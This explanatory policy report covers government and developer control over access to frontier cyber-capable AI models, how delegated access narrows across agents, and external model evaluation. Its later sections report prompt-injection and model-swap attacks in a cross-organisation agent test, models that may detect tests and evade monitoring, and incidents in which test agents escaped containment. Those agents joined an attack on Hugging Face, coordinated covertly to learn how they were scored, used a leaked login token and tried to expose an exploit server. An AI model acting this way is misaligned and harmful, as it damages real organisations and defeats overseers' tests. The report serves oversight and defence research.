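The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result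 a "fragile truce". OpenAI made Sol public on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated it.

### The disputed list of trusted partners

The government kept a role after the bans ended. On 17 July the broadcaster CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now required government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. The Hungarian magazine PCWPlus, citing the same CNBC report, wrote more cautiously that the lists might need approval in future (*A Fehér Ház döntheti el, ki használhatja a legerősebb AI-modelleket*).

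Both accounts could be true. A company may be free to stay out of the programme but need the government's agreement on each partner once it joins. Staying out may also look risky to a company that has just seen a competitor lose its two best models in one evening.

Many details of the process remained confidential in August, according to Tucker (2026) in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director would not name the companies taking part in the testing (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). By September, businesses badly wanted trusted-partner status, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found that outsiders did not understand how the programme worked.

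On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits, which he described as "self-policing". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates. Each company is to have an internal monitoring team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and aims to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

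These commitments cover how companies monitor their own models and leave open who may use those models. They also don't cancel the June order's plan for choosing partners jointly. Anthropic's October rules include joint review of Specialized Access applications, the clearest sign that government review continued into the autumn. Anthropic also said it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. It described no joint review for its two lower tiers.

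The government's capacity to judge applicants or models is also in doubt. CAISI had no permanent director, and its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*). Critics feared that politics would influence its findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money.

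### The case for government approval and the objections

Officials worry that a model as good as Mythos at finding flaws could help attackers threaten critical networks. Anthropic's own assessment supports this concern, since the company rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A government may also know things that a developer cannot find out. For example, an intelligence agency might recognise an applicant as a front for a foreign army, or notice that a group one developer rejected has applied to another. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

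These arguments support reviewing who gets Mythos much better than they support withdrawing Fable. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. He added that if the aim was to beat China, the action was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". His objection concerns the evidence in this case and would not apply to a model with a proven and much larger lead.

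OpenAI followed the procedure but objected to it, arguing that this kind of government access process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and global partners and should not become the "long-term default". AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight". There was reason to worry about neutrality, because the Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic had sued.

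Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts in her commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that there are good arguments for tiers. She asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what people denied access can do about it. She contrasts the US order's classified threshold with the EU's AI Act, which gives regulators published legal powers to demand information and evaluate models. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the European powers let regulators inspect a model but not choose its customers.

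Hurel also asks whether 30 days is the minimum a cyber review needs or just the period the parties could agree on. The figure seems to have been negotiated, since it fell from 90 days across the drafts while industry officials asked for 14. She warns that without a shared standard, each company has to bargain with the government alone. A company that the government has just labelled a risk has little power to refuse.

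### What allied countries lose

The June directive made no exception for allies. It treated a British hospital the same as a Chinese ministry, and it applied to Northgate too, except for its one American tester. Hurel argues that the episode showed allied users that Washington could cut off their access to a frontier model overnight. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France that month, but she says the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

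She expects that richer allies may build their own models. The European Commission has announced a package on technological sovereignty, and a British group that includes the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. She also thinks other countries may rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen models.

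These ambitions predate the directive. Latam‑GPT, a Latin American model that Hurel also mentions, was public in February, four months earlier. The shutdown plausibly made such projects easier to justify. If they succeed, the United States will have less control over who uses powerful models, since neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department can switch off a model running in Singapore.

A customer such as Northgate therefore has to consider the United States as well as China, because the US government might force the supplier to cut the firm off, while China might force the firm to reveal what it does with a model. To reassure European customers about being cut off, Microsoft has publicly promised to go to court if any government orders it to stop its cloud operations in Europe.

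### Checks on people who rent computing power

None of these rules reaches people who train a model or download one, but those people still need computers, which they often rent. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a proposal from the research organisation GovAI, would have cloud companies verify who their large customers are.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes a four-part plan. The US government would set a threshold of computing power and adjust it over time to catch the development of high-risk frontier models without burdening everyone else. Cloud companies would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would also hire the staff and develop the expertise to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

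A company that cannot buy restricted chips may still be able to rent time on them, and the scheme is meant to close this gap in export controls. Renting also gives the authorities finer control than selling, because a cloud company can limit how much computing a customer uses or suspend the account, while the authorities cannot take back a chip after its sale.

A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary businesses would miss most people who misuse open weights, because running a downloaded model to look for software flaws takes far less computing than training a frontier model. The scheme would therefore work better against a state-backed company building a rival to Mythos than against a criminal group using someone else's model.

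US policy has moved towards such checks in stages. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for cyberattacks. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of restricted chips over the internet. Neither step by itself bound any cloud company. The June directive went further for hosted models by restricting foreigners' use of Fable and Mythos over the internet, even though the weights stayed with Anthropic and its cloud partners.

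## Deciding how far approved access may be passed on

Suppose that Northgate, the hypothetical London security firm, resolves Anthropic's concerns about its Beijing shareholder and gets Red Team Access. Anthropic's reviewers have checked the firm's registration and testing accreditation, but not its sales staff, its subsidiary in Shenzhen, the hospital that hires it to find weak points, or the software agent that the hospital runs overnight. All of these could end up using Northgate's access.

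An access scheme can handle sharing in three ways. Under *no inheritance*, the grant covers only the party the developer vetted, and everyone else gets what the public gets. Under *full inheritance*, anyone who receives access from the holder gets all of it. Under *narrowing inheritance*, the holder may pass access on, but each recipient gets at most what the previous one had, and anyone who passes it on can add limits.

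Narrowing can be written as an intersection of sets. If P₀ is the set of actions that the developer's grant allows, and P₁ to Pₙ are the sets that the later links in the chain allow, then the last user may do

P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

which means only the actions that appear in every set. A careless link cannot widen the result, because an action missing from P₀ stays missing. Under full inheritance the last user gets P₀, whatever the later links allow.

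Banning approved users from passing on their access is the easiest rule to enforce, but it shuts out a hospital that has no security team. Letting them pass on all of it would make vetting almost pointless, since an attacker could get access by becoming a customer of an approved firm. Narrowing access each time it is passed on avoids both problems if someone tracks the limits at every link. Anthropic and OpenAI both ban passing on access by default but allow certain kinds with separate approval.

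### Which employees a grant covers

Even without inheritance, a company can use its grant only through its staff, so the developer has to settle which of them it covers.

| The grant attaches to | Example | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole organisation | Claude Team plan | Every user | Covers people who do no security work |
| A workspace or project | Claude Console, OpenAI's API | People and software with access to that workspace or project | Covers customers' requests too, if they share the workspace |
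| A role | Claude Enterprise, ChatGPT workspaces | Anyone who holds the role | One person may hold several roles |
| A single request | OpenAI's Responses API | Whoever sends the request, if the project already has access | The sender chooses the setting |

Because each Anthropic account needs its own approval, Northgate's Shenzhen subsidiary would have to apply separately, and its location and ownership would count against it. OpenAI is less restrictive across products, since a company applies once and approval through the API also covers ChatGPT and Codex.

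Anthropic is less strict about cloud accounts. An approved organisation can link up to ten Amazon accounts or Google Cloud projects, and can add them after approval without applying again. The person who links an account has to prove that they administer it, but this doesn't show that everyone who uses the account works for the approved organisation.

Anthropic limits seats in the upper tiers to 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, while Defense Access has no default limit. A company can add people later without reapplying, but in the upper tiers it can add only members of the team named in its application. A company also cannot give seats to outside testers, because Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply for itself.

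In Claude Console, every organisation administrator takes up a seat, even those who never run a test, presumably because they could add themselves to the approved workspace at any time. A company with ten administrators therefore has room for only 15 testers under Specialized Access. If it exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose programme access until it complies, so appointing one administrator too many could halt a red team mid-test. The penalty is harsh, but it gives companies a reason to appoint few administrators.

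In ChatGPT, giving someone a second role can accidentally lift a restriction. According to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, permissions from ordinary roles add up, so a person can use a feature if one of their roles has it switched on, even if another has it switched off. If Daybreak follows this rule, a contractor with a restricted "visitor" role would still get it through a second role in the security group. Under a narrowing rule, either role could block access. OpenAI advises companies to leave Daybreak off in the workspace's default settings and turn it on only for the intended role. This reduces the risk, but someone still has to check who holds which roles.

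On OpenAI's API, only an organisation's owners can turn Daybreak on for a project. The head of a development team who owns only the project cannot extend the company's access to that team. A setting on each request narrows access further. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells customers to name Daybreak Blue in requests to GPT‑6 Sol, even if their organisation also has Red. This setting prevents accidents, but a thief with the project's key would choose the most permissive setting available.

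### Services and products for customers

Anthropic classifies use as internal or external according to whom the work is for. A bug bounty hunter who tests someone else's website is doing internal work if they act independently and within the programme's rules. Northgate would be doing external work if it ran the same test for a client. Anthropic divides external use by how directly the customer interacts with the model.

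| Type of external use | What the customer gets | Status on 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, such as a findings report or patched code | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | A tool built on the model, without the ability to direct the model or see its raw output | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Any other tool for customers, such as one that accepts their prompts | Not available |

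A vulnerability scanner shows why prompts and raw output matter. The customer presses a button, the model examines a login page, and the scanner reports that the page is open to attack and needs an update. If the customer could type instructions, they might ask for the attack itself. If the scanner displayed the model's answers unedited, one of them might contain a working exploit that nobody had asked for. A constrained product allows neither typed instructions nor unedited answers, which prevents both problems but also rules out the chat assistants that many security teams would find most useful.

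In a managed service, Northgate's staff operate the model and read the results before the client does. The firm can take on only as many clients as its staff can handle, while a product might serve thousands at once. Anthropic opened the categories in an order that fits these differences. In October, it was accepting applications only for managed services, and companies with products could only express interest. By December it had opened constrained products, but only for the lowest tier. It lists no such limit for managed services, so a firm with Red Team Access that wants to use exploit development for clients must have its own staff do the work.

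Human review does not remove all the risk. A useful penetration test report often explains how to repeat the attack, so that the client can check the repair. A dishonest client could hire Northgate to test the client's own copy of a common program, then use the report to attack other companies that run it. The request would look normal to Northgate's staff because the client would own the system they were testing.

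A firm has to apply separately for each service or product. For a managed service, it has to describe who operates the model and what customers receive, and a named company officer has to sign off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A firm that serves customers without approval breaks the programme's terms and can be removed.

### OpenAI's ban and its partners

OpenAI's standard Daybreak terms ban reselling access, embedding it in a product, and *proxying* (forwarding other people's requests through an approved account). They also exclude any other "downstream" access for customers. A company that wants to serve customers must join a separate partner programme.

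ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reports that, at the programme's launch, participating companies could use GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber in their security products and services but kept direct access to the model for themselves. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) extended this arrangement to Daybreak Blue and Red, still without giving customers direct access to the model. The partners included consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG, specialist testers such as NCC Group, and makers of security products such as CrowdStrike and Cisco.

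By December, the programme page *Daybreak Defense Network* described two forms of OpenAI partnership that closely resemble Anthropic's first two categories. In managed services, trained partner staff operate the models and customers receive the outcome. In product integrations, partners build approved capabilities into "bounded product workflows" with selected outputs. Sophos, for example, uses OpenAI's cyber models to check whether an attacker could exploit a weakness, and its analysts review the repair advice that follows.

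OpenAI lets its partners use stronger capabilities in their products than Anthropic does. Cisco is testing both Blue and Red in scanners that look for hidden threats in add-ons for AI agents, whereas Anthropic limits products to Defense Access. But Anthropic's conditions are clearer. It publishes its categories and accepts applications from any organisation already in the programme. OpenAI invites companies to express interest and contacts those whose plans fit, without guaranteeing inclusion or a timetable. It says safeguards "can include" identity checks, defined testing scopes and logging, depending on the work, so an outsider cannot tell which apply to a given product.

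Both developers also consider who benefits from the applicant's work. Anthropic is cautious about firms that serve military or intelligence customers. OpenAI asks applicants, including private companies, on its application form whether their request directly supports work for a government entity.

### How an agent shows whom it acts for

Proofpoint, another of OpenAI's partners, has built the cyber models into a software agent that investigates security alerts and recommends what staff should do next. An *agent* uses a model to plan a task and carry it out with other software, often without a person approving each step. It may hand parts of the task to other agents.

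The easiest way to let an agent work is to give it a person's login. The systems it visits then can't distinguish the agent from the person, and they log everything it does under the person's name. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and recommends delegation instead, in which the agent shows both its own identity and that of the person who authorised it.

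Much of the necessary machinery exists already. When someone allows a calendar app to read their flight bookings, the airline usually gives the app a *token*, a digital pass with limited rights, so that the app never needs the person's password. The standard for this is OAuth 2.0, and OpenID Connect adds proof of who the person is. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend both standards to agents. A person first logs in with an identity provider and registers the agent there. The agent then carries three tokens:

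- The user's ID token identifies the person.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the person signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to check whether the person has cancelled it.

A hospital server that receives a request from the agent can check the signature, look up both identities and compare the request with the permitted scope. If the agent's pass only covers reading logs, the server can refuse a request to delete one.

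Writing down the scope is harder than checking it. An administrator might tell an agent to "test the booking system but stay away from anything sensitive", and a model could reasonably misread "sensitive". South and colleagues consider such instructions too unreliable to be the only control. They recommend formal rules that list the files, servers and tools an agent may use, which ordinary software can enforce. A model can translate the administrator's instruction into these rules for the administrator to review. If someone later tricks the agent, the rules still limit the damage.

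Formal rules work less well for open-ended tasks. "May use the booking server" is easy to enforce, but "may look for flaws and must not develop an attack" is harder because it describes a purpose, and both activities may use the same tools. This distinction separates the cyber tiers. The hospital's permissions can therefore limit where an agent works, but the model's own safeguards still have to limit what kind of attack it can build.

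#### When agents hire other agents

The narrowing rule is necessary when agents delegate to other agents. A hospital's agent might ask a second agent to test a patch, and the second might ask a third to examine a file. South's white paper calls reducing permissions at each step *scope attenuation* and describes two ways to do it. In the first, an agent asks a central server for a token with fewer permissions to pass on. The server can apply one policy and cancel tokens easily, but each handover takes extra time. In the second, the token's format lets any holder make a weaker copy without contacting the issuer. This suits large, fast-changing groups of agents, but cancelling access is difficult because copies may already have spread down the chain.

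An agent can do a lot in ten minutes, so a short expiry time alone gives little protection. South therefore suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows as well as how long it lasts.

Agents that work for several people at once pose another difficulty. Suppose one of Northgate's testers with Red Team Access adds an agent to a chat channel that 40 developers also read. If the agent works with the tester's permissions, the developers see answers they could not have obtained themselves. South's white paper recommends matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output, which here would limit the agent to the developers' permissions. It adds that no widely used protocol supports such shared agents.

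*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a standard way to record and validate a chain of delegation. But in April 2026, *AI Identity* (2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every server along a chain trace the authorisation back to the original person. A developer can now require in its contracts that access narrow as it is passed on, but cannot yet buy a common system that proves this across companies.

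*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a fictional example of what could go wrong without such a record. An AI assistant offers to speed up its user's home internet, and the user accepts. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in cheaper agents from other companies, and the user's home network ends up connecting through a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one authorised the connection. The paper calls tying each action to a responsible human "thin" identification and compares it with the know-your-customer (KYC) rules in finance.

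They propose a new kind of company that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate to be legally valid, so anyone could trace the action to the owners, and the AI manager could give subordinate agents limited permissions. They argue that voluntary adoption would not be enough, so the proposal depends on new law, which the developer of a cyber programme can't enact.

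Agents also weaken seat limits. Arbel and colleagues cite a claim by the makers of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents. If a cyber model could do the same, 75 approved testers could direct up to 7,500 agents. The limit would still restrict who gives the orders, but it would be a poor guide to how much work the company does with its grant.

### A test of limits between organisations

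Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested whether checks outside the model can keep agents within their permissions when they work across organisations. They simulated eight organisations that resemble universities, each with five agents: one each for admissions, financial aid, student records and advising, and one that deals with outsiders. ATI has five layers:

1. The identity layer checks that the sender holds the right cryptographic key.
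2. The trust layer checks that a recognised organisation issued the agent's certificate and vouches only for its own agents.
3. The attestation layer checks that the agent still has its approved model, tools and standing instructions.
4. The policy layer checks every attempt to read or change a database.
5. The accountability layer records each permitted action in a signed log and blocks nothing.

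Nguyen and Husain tried 14 kinds of attack in two of the eight organisations. They used five wordings and five models, usually making 75 attempts at each kind. A panel of models judged whether each attempt had been stopped. The next table gives the results most relevant to passing on access.

| Attack | Stopped with no ATI checks | Stopped with all four blocking layers |
|---|---:|---:|
| One organisation tells another to change its own records | 15% | 71% |
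| A compromised partner sends harmful content | 37% | 100% |
| Someone secretly swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters the agent's standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| An agent is told to take another office's data | 44% | 67% |
| Hidden instructions in a document mislead the agent | 51% | 52% |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

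The first row is closest to the inheritance problem. In one run, an agent at the first organisation asked an agent at the second to mark a student as graduated. Without ATI, the second agent changed the record. With ATI, the policy layer traced the request to its origin and blocked the change, because requests from other organisations could only read records. The limit stayed with the request after it reached another organisation's agent, as narrowing requires. The other 29% of attempts still counted as successes for the attacker, partly because the rule applies only when the agent uses the database-writing tool.

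Attestation would be useful for constrained products, which Anthropic approves based on a description of what they do and how customers interact with them. A later change to a product's instructions could let customers direct the model, and attestation that checks those instructions would reveal the change. In ATI, however, the report comes from the computer that runs the agent, so an operator who controls that computer could falsify it.

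The simulation doesn't test delegation tokens. All eight organisations ran in a single process, where one monitor could see every action and its origin, so tokens weren't needed. Real companies can't see into each other's systems, and Nguyen and Husain leave tokens for a real deployment. The results therefore support narrowing as a rule but don't show that it could be enforced reliably when access passes from one company to another.

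The overall figure also needs some caution because, for three of the 14 attacks, Nguyen and Husain measured only the starting point and the layer they expected to work, then filled in the rest. The other 11 attacks showed nearly the same gain, with the share stopped rising from 40% to 80%. Results for attacks that no layer addressed moved by 10 to 25 points anyway, so the rise from 44% to 67% may be due to chance. The agents used small or old models, such as GPT‑4o‑mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and four of the five judges were also among the models under test. The checks did little harm to ordinary work. Harmless tasks succeeded 92% of the time with them and 91% without, and each request took about 174 millionths of a second longer.

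### One request through four links

Suppose Northgate sells a patch checker, which Anthropic has approved as a constrained product. A hospital buys it for its booking and payroll servers. The hospital installs a patch on the booking server and sends an agent to confirm that the patch works. The checker tries a known exploit against the server and reports whether the attack fails.

| Link | Permitted techniques | Permitted systems | Time limit |
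|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate's Red Team grant | Validation, penetration testing, exploit development | Any system it has authority to test | Until Anthropic withdraws it |
| The patch checker | Validation | Any customer's system under contract | Until Anthropic withdraws approval |
| The hospital's contract | Validation | Booking and payroll servers | 31 March |
| The agent's credential | Validation, up to five times | Booking server | Two hours |
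| What remains | Validation, up to five times | Booking server | Two hours |

The last row shows the narrowest entry from each column. Here the agent's credential is the narrowest in every column, but it doesn't have to be. If the hospital had carelessly given the agent permission to develop exploits, the patch checker's limit would still apply.

Now suppose the agent reads a log in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to copy the patient records. Whether the agent's next request is allowed may depend on which of the three rules applies.

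| Request | No inheritance | Narrowing | Full inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Northgate tester develops an exploit for Northgate's own network | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent validates the patch on the booking server | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| The agent validates a patch on the payroll server | Refused | Refused by the agent's credential | Allowed |
| The agent asks for an exploit that copies patient records from the booking server | Refused | Refused by the patch checker | Allowed |

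Full inheritance fails on the last request because the agent would have Northgate's whole grant, including exploit development. The rule that users may attack only systems they have authority to test would not help much, since the hospital owns the server and sent the agent. Giving the agent no inherited access would also stop the theft, but the hospital could not then use the product to check its patch. Narrowing would not stop an attacker whose hidden instruction stayed within the agent's permissions, for example by telling the agent to report that the patch had worked when it had not. ATI likewise failed to stop hidden instructions.

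No single company can enforce the whole chain. Anthropic can apply the Defense Access safeguards to requests from the patch checker, but it can't see the hospital's contract or the agent's credential. Northgate has to restrict the checker to the two servers in the contract, and either the checker or the booking server has to verify the agent's credential. If Northgate's software doesn't check the credential, the agent can also test the payroll server, and the request would look to Anthropic like any other validation request.

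Cancelling access has to work along the same chain. If Anthropic withdraws Northgate's grant, the patch checker's requests lose their special treatment at once, because every request goes through Anthropic. If the hospital cancels only the agent's permission, the cancellation may not reach the checker before the credential expires. The limit of five validations then matters more than the two-hour limit, since an agent that had already used three could run only two more.

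## Exempting testing, research and local use

A government laboratory testing whether a model can attack a power grid has to see the model try. With safeguards on, the model mostly refuses, which reveals little about what it can do.

Independent researchers need a different exemption. They try to break a model's safeguards to report the weakness, and they want the developer to promise not to close their accounts for it. Companies that test their own servers argue that the developer has no reason to stop them, because nobody outside the company can get hurt.

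The risks also differ, because an evaluator receives a capability that the public doesn't have, while a researcher only keeps an existing account. The company's argument depends on facts about its network that the developer can't see in a prompt.

### What outside evaluators get to see

Government institutes test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with CAISI, the US testing centre, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also reached agreements with CAISI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would study model versions with reduced or removed safeguards and test them in classified environments. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according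 to ExecutiveGov.

OpenAI has also let private evaluators test early versions of its models since GPT‑4, and for GPT‑5 it arranged tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. But testers often had little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists two weeks for GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and eight days for GPT‑5.5 at the biosecurity group SecureBio. AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch.

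Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that more time with a finished model would still leave gaps in external testing. Some of the worst failures, in its view, may happen while a company uses a model internally, long before release. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. After testing GPT‑5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that if a later model misbehaved much less, it might have learned to evade detection. METR thought that only deep access to internal systems could rule this out.

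Limited access constrained the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, described as often wrong or overconfident.

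### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor's access depends on its task.

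| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data and flagged behaviour | OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Its own analysis platform, used inside OpenAI | It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
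| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. Transluce staff work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, on OpenAI's devices and without payment. OpenAI approves each staff member beforehand and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version. Transluce can say publicly which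 requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its limits as an essential part of the deal. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

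Critics said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the pledge, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises are largely in the assessors' own announcements. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, though he thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work.

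These agreements are for testing whether OpenAI's models behave as intended during training and internal use. None of the four assignments covers whether Daybreak's tiers keep attackers out, so they will provide little evidence about customer vetting.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares such arrangements using four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that could rule out significant deception by the company. It regards the lowest level as the best of current practice and recommends it for frontier AI in general, with the second level for the leading companies. The upper two are not yet feasible. OpenAI's pilots go further than giving assessors a week with a finished model, but assessors who must ask OpenAI for each new document still have far too little access to rule out deception.

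### How much access an audit needs

Developers fear that sharing a model's internals will expose trade secrets, while auditors tend to ask for as much access as they can get. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much the extra access helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied how much of the audited model's internals a probe could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

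One probe estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. A second was meant to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and a third to detect lies by four open-weight language models. With the least access, a probe used only the model's answer. More access added the probabilities behind the answer, and then the *hidden layers*, the intermediate calculations between input and answer. On the two detection tasks, a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

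| Audit task | Gain from seeing further into the model | Gain from more queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two groups | Average error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Average error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, given a fairly large probe |
| Swapped answers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model |
| Lies | The first hidden layer adds 0.13, each further one 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |

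An auditor checking for bias may therefore do well with an ordinary account and many queries. For detecting lies, a little access to the model's hidden layers made up for having much less data. A probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 scored by a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98. A developer could use such results to offer access to one layer instead of the whole model, although for Mistral, one of the four models, results kept improving as the probe was given deeper access.

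The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra data sometimes lowered it. This weakens the case for settling on one layer, because an auditor looking for deception in a new model does not know what form it will take. The first two tasks also used small classifiers that Goyal and colleagues had trained for the purpose. None of the tasks tests whether a model can write an exploit. If a model refuses to write one, an evaluator with access to every hidden layer would still have to get past the refusals to find out whether it can.

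### What happened when tests were not contained

Evaluators who switch off a model's safeguards rely on containment. They let the model attack anything it can reach because all of it is meant to be simulated. In the summer of 2026, several testers found that their models could also reach real systems.

| Test | What the testers assumed | What happened | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal cyber evaluation | The agents were isolated | About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
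| AISI's simulated networks | Agents would use the internet to fetch tools | AISI found 19 events outside the permitted scope | AISI stopped the related tests and isolated the machines |
| Irregular's hacking exercises for OpenAI | The models had no internet connection | A model broke into a real website | Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards |
| Tests of Claude models | The tests could not reach real organisations | Claude models breached three of them | Anthropic halted outside cyber tests for several weeks |

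The figures on the Hugging Face attack come from METR's August report. The report found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Axios reported the pause in training.

In an August post on the next two incidents, OpenAI (2026) explained how the models got out. AISI had turned off the classifiers on GPT‑5.6 Sol and deliberately given its agents live internet access, so that their conditions would be close to a human attacker's. The prompt named the networks they could attack and some they could not, but it included no rules for using the internet. Sol found a GitHub login token that another developer's agent had left in public and used it while looking for a way into the simulated network. It also registered accounts with outside companies. Separately, it tried to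 make a server carrying exploit code reachable from the public internet. The setup did not work, and AISI found no sign that anyone had connected to it. The tests began on 25 July, and AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days later. Containing the activity then took about an hour.

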